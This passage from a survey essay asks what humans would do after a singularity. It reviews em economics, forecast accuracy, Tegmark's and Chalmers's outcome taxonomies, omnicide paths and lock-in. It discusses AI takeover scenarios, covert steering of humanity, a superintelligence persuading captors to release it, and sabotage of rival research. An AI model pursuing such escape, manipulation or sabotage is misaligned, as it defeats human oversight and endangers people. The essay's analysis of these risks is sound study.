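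These limits are so high that they rule out almost nothing people care about. The limit on erasing bits is also less restrictive than it seems, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps, which erase nothing and so have no minimum heat output. In practice, machines make errors, and clearing them produces heat.

We also can't use physics to work out which physically possible events will happen. Genewein and colleagues point out that a machine far above the human level would not be omnipotent, and might be unable to cure ageing or upload a human brain. So even the premise of the Defeatist Hypothesis is doubtful.

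The speed of light is more informative, because it affects how minds could organize themselves. A signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, a delay people hardly notice. To a mind that thought a million times faster than we do, it would feel like eighteen and a half hours, so such a mind could not run smoothly as a single system spread over the planet. We might therefore expect very fast minds to gather in a few places, and distant groups of them to make many decisions separately. This prediction about geography and politics follows from a physical constant and an assumption about speed.

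### What competition would produce

Economists can often predict the result of competition without knowing what any competitor thinks. If everyone can see that a new kind of business will eventually be very profitable, anyone who waits for the ideal moment to start will lose to somebody who starts a little earlier. Investors therefore start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, and this competition removes the extra profit. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used this reasoning to ask what could make the world economy grow explosively. He guessed from historical trends that this might happen in about a century and a half. A single technology could bring the change sooner only if it improved almost every kind of capital at once. Computers had not done so, partly because cheaper computers do little to speed up the training of skilled people.

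If workers could be copied, that bottleneck would disappear, because one worker could be trained and then copied any number of times. Hanson explored this possibility in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a whole brain emulation, a detailed model of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer and thinks as that brain did.

His central argument is about wages, and can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run, including hardware, electricity and cooling. Suppose also that when N programmers are at work, companies will pay each of them an hourly wage of $60 million divided by N. The wage falls as N rises because companies fill the most valuable jobs first.

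| Programmers at work | Hourly wage | Hourly profit from running one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $60 | $59 |
| 6 million | $10 | $9 |
| 30 million | $2 | $1 |
| 60 million | $1 | $0 |

As long as the last column is above zero, somebody can make money by copying another programmer, so copying continues until the wage falls to the cost of running a copy. If cheaper hardware then cut that cost to 50 cents, copying would start again and stop at 120 million programmers earning 50 cents each. The wage follows the price of hardware, however skilled the programmers are. Even if most programmers refused to be copied on such terms, the wage would still fall, because employers would need only one good programmer who agreed.

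Hanson combined this argument with standard results from economics, physics and psychology to describe a whole society. He expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, and ems would crowd into a few dense cities because communication delays would bother them. They would work for most of their waking hours, although virtual reality would make pleasant surroundings cheap. An em with too much to do might make a copy of itself for the afternoon, and the copy would then end or retire to a slower, cheaper life. The economy might double every month or so. Humans would live away from the em cities, and those who owned enough would be retired on their investment income. The era might last only a year or two, though a fast em would experience that as a thousand years or more.

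So Hanson has an answer to what humans would do, but critics have attacked its assumptions. Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, thought employers would choose the most docile ems and treat them as slaves, so their lives would be quite unlike those of the ambitious professionals in the book. Hanson also assumes that for a time nobody could edit an emulated mind very much. Bostrom had worried in 2004 that if people could edit such minds, competition would favour those without humour, play or love, and perhaps even without consciousness. Caplan and Bostrom both accept that competition would shape these minds, but disagree with Hanson about which traits it would favour.

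A more basic objection is that ordinary AI may come before ems. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but AI systems that aren't copies of brains already do a good deal of skilled work. The wage argument would still hold, because it applies to any worker that people can copy cheaply. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) mentions a version that Hanson published in 1994, in which human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy causes mass unemployment among ordinary humans. But most of what Hanson infers about ems' friendships, families and working habits depends on their having human minds. If the copied workers don't have human minds, we have no reason to expect them to live and work that way.

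The wage argument also depends on somebody being free to make the next copy. If a government allowed only 6 million programmers, the wage in the table would stay at $10. Anyone who secretly ran another copy could then make $9 an hour, so the limit would hold only if the government could enforce it everywhere. In 1998 Sandberg doubted that any one group would become so dominant. He expected rival researchers and early prototypes to come before any decisive technology, and he noted that the atomic bomb had not let the United States stop other countries from building their own. If he was wrong, and one government or machine could enforce whatever rules it liked, we could predict little about the future from competition and would need to know that government's or machine's goals.

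### Where the dominant values would lead

Bostrom's track hypothesis, also from 1998, is an attempt to predict the future from values. People will create the first superintelligence or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. Bostrom saw no reason to think that a mind would abandon its most basic values merely because it had become intelligent enough to do so. Its technology would also let it rearrange the world to suit those values. Each possible set of values therefore defines a destination, which Bostrom called an attractor, where the world contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour. Once events are on the track to an attractor, they will continue until they reach it.

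To use the hypothesis, a forecaster lists the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. The forecaster can then study people instead of posthumans, and some of those people may be alive now and willing to say what they value.

Human life after a singularity would depend greatly on which values shaped it. If the main goal were to produce as much pleasure as possible, the future might contain no humans, since human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce it. If the people in charge mainly wanted humans to govern themselves, humans would still exist and would spend much of their time governing. Bostrom also imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches. He couldn't see why anyone would build it, but admitted that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values that nobody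 had intended.

The possibility of such a mistake leaves a large gap in the method. If engineers can't reliably give a machine the values they want, we can learn little from a survey of influential people about the future it will bring about. There may also be several superintelligences with different goals, and then the result will depend on how they bargain or fight.

Another difficulty is that some values, such as wanting people to be free to change their minds, are incompatible with the world settling into any final state. Most people also value many things and disagree about how much of one they would give up for another, so even a sincere attempt to maximize what they value would require deciding how to combine those values. The track hypothesis works best for a single mind with a simple goal.

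### Predictions that begin with "if"

Hanson's conclusions depend on copyable workers and free competition, and Bostrom's depend on a dominant set of values that doesn't change. Both can say what would follow from these conditions without showing that they will come about. Armstrong and Sotala count anything that narrows down what we expect as a prediction. They divide predictions about AI into four classes, and they call this kind a scenario.

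| Class | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | Something will happen, often by a certain date | A machine will pass for human in a written conversation by 2000 |
| Scenario | If certain conditions hold, certain results will follow | If human-level AI is cheap and easy to copy, many people will lose their jobs |
| Plan | If someone carries out this plan, it will work | Engineers can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it |
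| Issue or metastatement | An approach faces this problem, or the whole field does | Nobody can build an AI without a new theory of knowledge |

They recommend reducing each prediction to something people could check, and looking for assumptions its author left unstated. One of their examples is a mathematical argument that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. The circumstances in the proof include countless ones that nobody will ever meet, so a machine could still outperform every human in every situation a human would ever face. Someone who overlooked this and took the result to rule out superintelligence would wrongly exclude a large class of futures.

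A scenario can be sound even if its conditions never come about. If nobody ever copies a worker, that won't refute the wage argument, though the argument will have had little practical use. But a detailed scenario can feel more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). *The Age of Em* makes far more than ten claims. A reader can learn a lot from it about how such a world would work and still think it very unlikely that every claim is right.

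Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, proposed a way to find neglected scenarios. He suggested collecting all the existing scenarios, including those without a singularity, and identifying the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption answers a question about the world, and these questions become the axes of a "scenario matrix". Each cell is one possible set of answers, and an empty cell is a scenario that nobody has developed.

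We can sort possible futures into four scenarios by asking whether people can copy minds and whether one power controls the world. *The Age of Em* describes the scenario with copying and no single power. If one power instead decided how many copies there would be, wages could be whatever that power liked, so we can infer almost nothing about that scenario from Hanson's argument, even though the technology is the same.

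Twelve questions of this kind would give a matrix of 4,096 cells. Nobody will write that many scenarios, and the matrix doesn't show which ones are likely enough to be worth writing. It also omits any scenario that depends on a question nobody has thought of. But it shows what a forecaster has assumed, which is useful when two people disagree about the future because they are describing different cells.

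### How good are long-range forecasts?

There is little evidence about how well people predict events decades ahead. Many old forecasts were too vague to check, and others concerned things that nobody kept measuring. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses both problems. One of its more precise examples, from 1980, predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual number was close, at about 6.1 billion, but population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

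The best test is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for changes in national borders.

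The researchers used the Brier score, which is (f − x)² for each forecast, where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other educated forecasters averaged 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than an even chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 to the others' 0.092. Errors about borders also grew two and a half times as fast with distance into the future as errors about nuclear weapons.

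So people can sometimes foresee events 25 years ahead, and knowing the subject sometimes helps. But the samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose events that change slowly. They acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a placid period of history. A singularity would be very different from slow change in a placid period.

Another of their results is more worrying, because it shows that a good record in quiet years tells us little about who would have foreseen a catastrophe. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, the others would have scored better, with 0.73 to the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better).

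People also find it hard to judge how risks add up over long periods. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A risk of 1 percent a year becomes 63 percent over a century. A forecaster who thinks only of the yearly figure will badly underestimate the total, while adding up the years gives 100 percent, which is too high. Anyone who expects humans to live safely alongside powerful machines for a thousand years needs the yearly risk to be far below 1 percent, because at that rate the chance of getting through would be about 1 in 23,000.

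In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and good general forecasters about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The two groups then argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind very much.

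Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor track record. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions made since the 1950s. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

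Vinge looks better than most of these forecasters so far, since his window of 2005 to 2030 still has about four years left in late 2026. Good's date of 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky's T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", and that year passed without one too, although he insisted the date was a target, not a prediction. Vinge's forecast was more likely to come true because its window was so long, but that also made it less useful for deciding when to prepare.

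Forecasters can learn faster by making many small predictions along the way. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month until machines become superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. The best score on a programming test was expected to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also had one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

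The AI Futures Project judged that most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule, though it admitted that some had been easy. It matters that the project was grading its own work. The result also depends on the method of counting, since averaging the categories puts progress at 65 percent of the scenario's speed and averaging the individual predictions puts it at 75 percent. If progress continued at 65 percent, machines would go from fully automating programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. The project expects this to happen about a year later because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

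This is a sensible way to forecast because each check lets the forecasters correct the rest of the story. But it works only while the scenario still resembles the world, and one year of predictions about programming tests and revenue is weak evidence about life after superintelligence.

Small errors also grow very large over a decade of exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of AI's effective computing power by multiplying three rates. Each year, hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If that continued for ten years, effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion. If the true rate were 5, it would grow by a factor of about ten million, a thousand times less. They warn that with this much uncertainty,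 the middle estimate may not be much use to decision-makers.

### Are we clueless about distant effects?

Even a good forecast of the world might not tell us what to do. Some philosophers argue that we are clueless about the long-term effects of our own actions, because nobody can follow how those effects spread. James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. This seems kind, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. If an action's remote effects are so much larger than its immediate ones, we seem never to know whether we are doing good.

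This differs from the claim that the world after a singularity is unpredictable. We might know roughly what that world will be like and still have no idea whether a particular law or research grant today will make it better.

In many cases the worry is less serious than it looks. If I help a stranger across the road, I may slightly change when she gets home, whom she meets and eventually which children are born. But I have no reason to think these changes are more likely to be bad than good, and the same would be true if I walked past. The unknown effects cancel out in my reasoning, so I can act on the effects I know about.

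The philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2016 that in other cases there are real reasons on both sides, and they don't cancel out merely because we can't weigh them precisely. For example, if a government slows down AI research, people might have more time to make the machines safer, but the delay might also let a less careful country take the lead, or cause a more sudden leap when the restrictions end. Most of the important decisions about a singularity are probably of this kind.

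One reply is that some choices leave people with more options than others, and we can often tell which ones do even when we can't tell where they will lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a society must choose between two ways of living with superintelligent machines. One of them is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing, and nobody yet knows which is which. If the society makes a permanent choice now, it has an even chance of being right, so the choice is worth 50 on average. Suppose it can wait and study the question instead, at a cost of 10. If its later decision will be right with probability q, waiting is worth

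100q − 10.

Waiting is better whenever q is above 0.6. If the society could be 70 percent sure of choosing correctly after studying the question, waiting would be worth 60, even if the society didn't yet know which choice it would make.

Extinction is the clearest example of losing options, because there would be nobody left to reconsider. A world government that could prevent anyone from ever replacing it would be another. People can try to avoid both without knowing what their descendants will want, just as parents can save money for a child without knowing what she will spend it on.

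This reply has limits. In the same sum, if people learn nothing while they wait, q stays at one-half and they have given up 10 for no benefit. They also need to be able to act on what they learn, and a government that waits may find that another country, or a machine, has already made the choice. Keeping every option open can also do harm, because someone may use that freedom to build a terrible weapon. People therefore still have to judge which options are worth keeping, which requires at least a rough idea of the futures in which they might use them.

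## In which futures would humans still have something to do?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sees four possible places for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than they are:

- extinction, in which no humans are left;
- isolation, in which humans survive but have little or nothing to do with the machines;
- inferiority, in which humans and machines share a world and humans are the lesser party;
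- integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers prefers integration to extinction, isolation or inferiority. Extinction is bad for us, and he thinks many people would dislike isolation because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority might be unworkable, since the machines would almost certainly run far faster than us, and it could make our lives much less significant. He thinks inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued our happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

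"Inferiority" can mean having less ability or having less power, and the two don't always go together, since a king can rule ministers much cleverer than he is. The options can also coexist in a single world, where some people might live apart from the machines while others depended on them or joined them.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve outcomes of the race to build superintelligence, which Conn (2017) briefly summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Tegmark doesn't sort them by Chalmers's options, but eight fit reasonably well. The other four don't fit because they involve no superintelligence.

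| Option | Tegmark's outcome | Who is in control | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Conquerors | Machines | Nothing, because the machines have got rid of them |
| Extinction | Descendants | Machines | The last humans watch their successors with a parent's pride |
| Isolation | Gatekeeper | Humans, but a machine stops them building another superintelligence | Run their own society, helped by robots slightly less intelligent than they are |
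| Inferiority | Benevolent dictator | One machine, openly | Choose among pleasant ways of life under strict rules |
| Inferiority | Protector god | One machine, in secret | Manage their own affairs, with unusually good luck |
| Inferiority | Enslaved god | The people who hold the machine captive | Whatever those people allow |
| Inferiority | Zookeeper | One machine | Live like zoo animals and lament it |
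| Integration, with isolation for some | Libertarian utopia | Property owners, above all the machines | Upgrade themselves, live on an income from land, or keep to human-only zones |
| No superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia | Humans | Create and invent things without needing to earn a living |
| No superintelligence | 1984 | A human surveillance state | Live under constant watch, with some AI research forbidden |
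| No superintelligence | Reversion | Humans | Live without modern technology, in the style of the Amish |
| No superintelligence | Self-destruction | Nobody | Nothing, because humans have wiped themselves out by other means |

### Extinction

People who hear that AI could kill everyone often ask how. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to answer them. By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, which gives five paths:

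- **Nobody.** Robots win legal rights, take over most jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Land then earns more under solar panels than under crops, so farming stops and most people starve.
- **States.** Governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a line. Each reply crosses another line, and the machines keep fighting even as the people they defend die out.
- **Institutions.** A robotics company in an armed conflict with governments releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails.
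- **Individuals.** People get used to committing atrocities in simulated worlds, and some come to want the real thing. A small group with AI assistants carries it out.
- **The AI itself.** The machines intend the killing.

A case that fits several paths counts under the earliest one. The list covers every possible omnicide only because any omnicide is either intended or unintended, so it can't show that any path is likely. Each story also depends on a long chain of events, so it is unlikely to come true as told. Some of the dates already look too early. In the story about the robotics company, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025, but people were still directing that research in late 2026.

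The drone war and the pathogen don't obviously require machines more intelligent than people, so humans could die out from either one without reaching a singularity.

In the story where nobody intends to kill anyone, people have plenty to do until near the end, and for years an ordinary day would seem quite pleasant. They make friends with robots, argue about whether robots have feelings, and elect politicians who all but promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend. By the time they protest, they have no economic or political power. The story is an extreme case of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence little by little.

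Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, because it is slower and so less urgent. Tegmark includes it. He thinks that people who are educated, entertained and busy might have so few children that humanity disappears within a few thousand years, even if no machine interferes. Rough arithmetic supports the timescale. Suppose that women have 1.5 children each on average, when 2.1 would keep the population steady. Each generation is then r = 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71, times the size of the one before, and after n generations a population of N₀ has shrunk to

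N₀rⁿ.

Starting from 8 billion, this falls below one person after 68 generations, or about two thousand years. The birth rate would probably not stay so low for that long, because groups that wanted large families would make up a growing share of the population. But the example shows that a future that ends in extinction can still include two thousand years of people going to school, falling in love and arguing about politics.

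### Isolation

Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over at all, because very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, or be able to. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. In this possibility, which Nielsen called "Limited AI", machines might dominate some niche that people don't occupy, just as humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means. Humans would carry on much as before in other areas, and might even use the machines, as they use the fungus that produces penicillin.

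Another of the 1998 commentators similarly thought that if a small group advanced beyond everyone else's view, most of humanity would barely notice. In such a world, people would spend an ordinary day doing roughly what they do now.

The comparison with bacteria is less comforting because humans have none of the advantages that help bacteria do so well. Bacteria live in places we have no use for, they are extremely numerous, and some can double their numbers in twenty minutes, so they recover quickly when we attack them. We also use a lot of land and energy, and Chalmers names space and energy as things that machines and humans may compete for. In the story about solar panels, the machines had a more profitable use for the farmland and didn't need any desire to dominate people.

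Isolation therefore seems to need a border the stronger side will respect. Tegmark imagines one in his libertarian utopia, where the only rule is to respect private property. Much of the Earth consists of machine zones full of factories and computers. Groups of humans have set up zones where the law forbids selling property to non-humans and keeps out enhanced people and any machine with human-level general intelligence. Life there is like life today, but richer and more convenient, with little poverty and cures for most diseases, though the residents understand little of what happens elsewhere. Since their economy is largely separate from the machines' economy, people there presumably still have to teach children, mend roofs and cook in restaurants. They may have more necessary work to do than anyone outside.

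Tegmark doubts that this arrangement would last. Kurzweil expects machines to respect humans for having given rise to them, but Tegmark replies that we show no such gratitude to our DNA, since we use birth control to avoid passing it on. Machines could also acquire the land legally, by persuading residents to campaign for the right to sell it. A parent with a dying child might then sell a field to pay for a cure that only the machines could provide.

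The Gatekeeper is a more secure form of isolation because it depends on a machine's goal rather than on a bargain. It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another one, with as little interference as possible. It might start by spreading the idea that people should govern themselves. If researchers tried to build a rival anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing some of their memories. People could take up almost any occupation except building another superintelligence. The Gatekeeper would not help them, though, or stop them from causing great suffering or even dying out. If spreading through space required a superintelligence, humans might never leave the Solar System.

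### Inferiority

Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and asked readers to think of the different ways we relate to animals. We keep dogs as companions, race horses, eat pigs, experiment on mice, poison rats and ignore most beetles. How an animal spends its days depends heavily on which of these relations it has with us. Its intelligence may not help it much, since we eat pigs even though they are quite clever.

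Vinge applied the comparison partly to artificial minds. He wrote that a posthuman world would still need plenty of workers with roughly human abilities, and that some of them might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, yet so devoted to one task that we would put a person like that in a mental hospital. They might be the nearest thing to humans in that world, and we could say exactly what they would do.

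In Vinge's best case, humans become their own successors, and those who prefer to stay as they are receive "benign treatment". He suggested the successors might even let these people appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. He didn't think a superhuman machine would really be their tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

Whether superintelligent machines would treat humans well depends on what the machines want. Chalmers considers whether intelligence alone might make them kind. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and intelligence goes with rationality, a superintelligence should be moral too. David Hume, by contrast, held that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Chalmers leans towards Hume, though he isn't certain. If Hume was right, humans who want machines to be kind will have to give them kind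 aims.

Tegmark's most detailed picture of a future in which humans still have something to do is the benevolent dictator scenario. One machine runs the world, and everyone wears a bracelet through which it can watch, punish, sedate or kill them. The machine has abolished poverty and disease, and it divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes. Somebody might spend a week in the knowledge sector learning the final laws of physics, go to parties in the hedonistic sector at the weekend, then recover on a beach in the wildlife sector. Other sectors include religious ones with strictly enforced rules, a traditional one where people grow their own food without fear of famine, and a prison. Anyone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from that sector. All children learn that they are free to move between sectors.

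People in this world have many things to do, but some important activities are missing. Nobody can challenge the ruler, have as many children as they like, or build another superintelligence. Scientific research has become a kind of puzzle, since the machine already has the answers. Tegmark expects many people to find such lives pleasant but meaningless.

The protector god also wants people to be happy, but it thinks they need to feel in control, so it hides and helps in ways that look like luck. Tegmark suggests that it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke if it had existed in the 1930s. It could also give a sleeping scientist the idea for a useful invention. To stay hidden, it has to let some disasters happen, just as British codebreakers in the Second World War let some German submarine attacks go ahead to avoid revealing what they knew.

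Daily life under a protector god would look the same as it would without one. People would go to work, vote, do research and take credit for the results. They could describe what they did accurately and still be badly wrong about how much they had affected the outcome.

In the "enslaved god" future, a few people keep a superintelligence captive and use what it invents, so humans hold power over a machine more capable than they are. For everyone else, life could range from a world without disease or poverty to one where the controllers use people as slaves and gladiators. People may also have real technical work to do. Controllers who fear tricks can safely use only inventions that humans understand and can build themselves, so they need engineers to study each design. Greater caution would create more of this work but reduce what the controllers gain from the machine.

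Chalmers thinks confining a superintelligence would almost certainly fail. To be useful at all, a machine must have some effect on us, even if we only observe it. A superintelligence that knew enough about human psychology could work out what would make someone let it out. He does think confinement could be useful for a while with earlier, weaker systems. Tegmark adds that if rival groups each held a superintelligence, whichever group seemed ahead would be tempted to attack, and any group that was behind would be tempted to loosen the controls on its own.

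Even if there were only one captive machine, its controllers would have to govern themselves well for as long as it existed. Tegmark warns that their aims, even if noble at first, could become horrible for everybody else after a few generations.

### Integration

Chalmers argues that, in the long run, humans who wanted to match the machines would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. They might upload themselves, as emulations like Hanson's ems, and then improve the emulations. People could create the first superintelligence this way. Or superintelligent machines that already existed might upload and improve people, perhaps because their designers had made them value human improvement.

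Tegmark's libertarian utopia also has mixed zones, which illustrate what people might do after such a change. Most minds there are software. They move between computers, borrow robot bodies to visit the physical world, and make backup copies of themselves. They can share experiences as easily as we share photographs, so they copy and enjoy each other's best ones repeatedly, and they delete their own dull ones. Tegmark imagines uploaded versions of Kurzweil and two friends taking turns designing virtual worlds to explore together, and sometimes flying in the real world as winged robots.

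Some residents of the mixed zones remain ordinary humans. Land is the only thing they own that the machines want to buy, which makes it extremely expensive. Most landowners have sold a small part of their land for a permanent income for themselves and their descendants, so they no longer have to work. Anyone who owned no land when the machines arrived would have nothing to sell, and Tegmark warns that some people in this world could end up in squalor or servitude.

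Tegmark says most AI researchers expect superhuman machines to come before uploads. If so, the machines would decide whether any humans got to join them, and they might find an uploaded human about as interesting as we would find a simulated snail. He notes that hardly anyone bothers to run spreadsheet programs from the 1980s, even though modern computers can.

### What the people who build the machines describe

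The heads of AI companies usually describe something close to Vinge's best case, with humans still in charge. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families, make things, play games and swim in lakes. He also expects them to find new jobs, which might look as unreal to us as many of today's jobs would to a medieval farmer. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a future in which powerful AI defeats most diseases and reduces poverty, and people still find meaning in activities that machines do better. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he discussed the dangers, including machines with harmful aims of their own, people who use AI to seize power, and an economy that needs much less human work.

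Altman assumes that engineers first learn to make machines do what people want, and that no one person, company or country then controls too much of the resulting power. In his hopeful essay, Amodei also assumes that people can manage the risks, and he gives democracies a leading role. Both are therefore describing a future in which the hardest problems are handled well. Both also run companies that sell AI and need investors. Critch and Tsimerman say little about the benefits of AI, partly because they expect the companies' advertisements to cover them thoroughly. A commercial interest doesn't make a forecast false, and most companies wouldn't include warnings like Amodei's in their marketing, though a warning that a product may be immensely powerful can also impress investors.

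Researchers at a large AI company have put figures on a less dramatic change. Genewein and colleagues use the phrase "Cognitive Industrialization" for a world in which the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. They assume that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold each year. A task that costs C today would then cost

C / 4ᵗ

after t years. If it costs $1 billion now, it would cost about $244,000 in six years and $954 in ten. This could happen even if the best systems never became any more capable. They add that many mental tasks might still require humans. Those tasks would hold up everything else, which would make companies keener to automate them too. On this account there could be valuable work for people for some time, but any particular job might be a target precisely because it was valuable.

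### What researchers expect

Surveys give some indication of how likely researchers think a good outcome is, but very little of what people would be doing. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence". The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts estimated about a one in three chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

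A short version of the paper came out in 2014, so the answers predate today's AI systems. The wording is also too broad to distinguish between Chalmers's options. An expert who feared extinction and one who feared life in a comfortable zoo could both have answered "extremely bad", and two experts could have imagined the same benevolent dictator and disagreed about whether that world was good or bad.

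### Where the question has an answer

If humans go extinct, the question of what they will do no longer applies. This happens in Tegmark's "conquerors" and "self-destruction" scenarios, and on any of Critch and Tsimerman's five paths if nobody survives. It also happens in Tegmark's "descendants" scenario, but only once the last humans have died, which might take a long time.

In some other futures the answer is trivial. People in a zoo do what the keeper allows, and in a cruel version of the enslaved-god future, they do what the god's owners demand. Limited AI is a happier case, because people mostly keep doing what they do now. Under reversion, they farm much as people did in the past.

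What humans would do is an open question wherever people have security and a real choice of how to live. This includes the benevolent dictator's sectors, the Gatekeeper's world, the egalitarian utopia and the mixed zones, though it is also debatable whether the mixed zones' uploaded residents are still human. Someone who knew every rule of such a world still might not know how people would spend their time, because that would depend on what they wanted.

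Nobody knows which of these futures will happen. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark says he really doesn't like it when people ask what will happen, as though the answer were already fixed. Humans are building these machines, so he thinks they should ask which future they want, whereas they could only wonder what a superior alien civilization would do if it were about to land. He put his twelve outcomes to an online vote.

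## Would human decisions still affect what happens?

Tegmark's online vote makes sense only if people can influence which future they get. They clearly have some influence now, while they are still building the machines, but it is less clear how much they would have afterwards. The American constitution still affects how Americans live, about two hundred years after the men who drafted it died. Choices made before the Singularity could likewise shape everything after it, even if no later human choice made any difference.

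### Setting the initial conditions

Vinge thought that if the Singularity can happen, nobody can prevent it. He argued that advances in automation give people an advantage in business, war or even art, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But he also thought that people can set the initial conditions and so have some influence over how it happens.

These two claims are hard to reconcile. Vinge also applied his argument about competition to safety rules built into machines. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than one without them, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous kind. But if competition is strong enough to make a ban fail, it will probably also prevent most attempts to set initial conditions carefully, because care takes time and money. And if people can cooperate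 well enough to insist on careful designs, they may be able to cooperate on delay. People have held back from a technology before, since no country is known to have cloned a human being, though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. However, nobody expected human cloning to provide a military advantage.

In September 2026 several people in the AI industry acted on the view that decisions made now will matter later. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A few days later Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, let outside safety organisations examine their unreleased models, and agree on common standards. It also called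 for strong international agreements on safety. Altman supported the proposal and promised to give such organisations access, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

Amodei accepts much of Vinge's argument. He asked for standards and treaties because a company that slowed down alone might simply lose its lead. Altman's firm promise was about access, which costs a company much less than slowing down. It is reasonable to doubt that companies will restrain themselves when restraint would reduce their profits. Still, asking for more time would make little sense unless people could use it to change what happens afterwards.

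### How one decision could last for millions of years

The years around the Singularity might matter far more than other years because of lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are fixed for a very long time and later choices cannot change them. The most careful argument that lock-in is possible is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought publishes. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can, would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It doesn't claim that anyone will build one.

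To see why this would be new, consider why no institution has managed it so far. Dictators die, and their successors want different things. Officials reinterpret the founding rules to suit themselves, soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and neighbours invade. AGI could deal with these problems roughly as follows:

1. **Recording the goals.** A written constitution has gaps, which later judges fill with their own opinions. The founders could instead store a whole mind that understood what they wanted. It might be an AI trained for the purpose or an emulation of one of the founders, and the institution could consult it about cases that nobody had foreseen.
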